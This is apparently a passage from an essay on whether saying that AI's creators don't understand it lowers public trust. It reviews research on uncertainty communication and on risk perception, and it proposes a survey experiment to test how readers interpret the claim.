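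A range tells readers how much is uncertain. If unemployment fell by between 50,000 and 150,000, they know that it fell. "Even its creators don't understand it" sets no limits on what is unknown, so it resembles the wording that did lower trust, and it is vaguer than anything van der Bles and colleagues tested. Their results therefore don't establish that journalists can report what AI developers don't know without lowering trust.

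Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review reached a similar conclusion. They found that measured error, such as a range or a probability, usually had a positive effect on audiences or none, while disagreement among experts was the most likely to have a negative effect. Results were mixed for gaps in knowledge, which include the claim that a model's creators don't understand it. So there is fairly good evidence that readers will react calmly to a report that a chatbot gets 5 per cent of a certain kind of question wrong, but no such evidence for the bare statement that nobody understands the chatbot.

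### Risks "unknown to science"

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) offers another way to think about this. People had rated 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear war, on 18 characteristics, including how new, fatal and controllable each one was. Slovic and his colleagues found two main groups of characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together across the hazards. One, which he called "dread risk", included a lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other, "unknown risk", included being seen as new, impossible to observe, slow to cause harm and unknown to science.

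"Uncontrollable" and "unknown to science" were therefore in different groups. People thought microwave ovens, then fairly new in kitchens, were poorly understood but not very dreadful. They thought nuclear war was terrifying but that scientists understood it quite well. Ordinary people can evidently believe that science doesn't understand something without also believing that the thing is out of control.

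The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Scores for unknown risk were much less closely related to those views. If the same is true of AI, a headline about what developers can't explain would worry readers less than one about what developers can't control. Axios connected the two ideas with the word "because".

Slovic also argued that accidents affect public opinion more when people think the technology is poorly understood. A train crash that kills many people may change little outside the families affected, because everyone knows roughly how trains fail, while a small nuclear reactor accident can look like a warning of much worse to come. This may help explain why the attack on Hugging Face received so much attention even though OpenAI could shut its agents down. But Slovic's ratings are about four decades old,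 and they describe how people compared whole technologies, not how people respond to one more article about a technology they already use every day.

### What nobody has tested

No well-known experiment seems to have tested how readers are affected by the claim that even AI's creators don't understand it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys. Only 12.4 per cent (about 31 studies) used survey experiments, and 3.2 per cent (about eight) analysed news coverage. With so few studies of either kind, it isn't surprising that researchers have overlooked the effect of one common phrase.

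No direct evidence shows whether readers take "nobody understands it" to mean that nobody ever could. Wuttke and colleagues can't settle this, because they had already told participants that nobody could. The people given the tax version read that independent verification was "simply not possible", so they didn't have to infer it.

The evidence that readers go on to conclude that AI is out of control is a little better, but it comes from published writing rather than experiments. Preaching Today's sermon illustration and Emarat Al Youm's summary, for example, both turned a more careful claim into a stronger one. But both outlets wanted to attract readers of their own, so they may have exaggerated on purpose, and ordinary readers may be more cautious.

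Opinion polls can't show how this coverage affects readers. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 40 per cent of US adults think AI will make society worse, and that 59 per cent don't trust companies to manage it responsibly. But the survey didn't record which stories people had read, and they can also worry about AI because of their jobs, their children or a bad experience with a chatbot. Even if the most worried people had read the most alarming stories, they might have chosen those stories because they were already worried.

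Distrust of companies could also affect how people take the claim. When a chief executive says that nobody understands the company's product, someone who trusts the company may hear an honest admission, while someone who doesn't may hear an excuse prepared in advance.

Researchers could test how readers understand the claim with a simple experiment, in which three randomly assigned groups read the same short news story about a chatbot. One group would read the story with no comment on what developers understand. Another would also read that even the creators don't understand the system. The third would read that developers built the system and know how often it makes mistakes, but can't yet trace how it reaches a particular answer. Researchers would then ask everyone whether scientists could ever explain the system, whether the company could correct it and whether the company could switch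 it off. Asking these questions separately would show whether people who think a system is unexplained also think nobody can stop it.

The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). That is roughly 1,200 people in total, about as many as Wuttke and colleagues recruited for a survey that most people finished in less than seven minutes.
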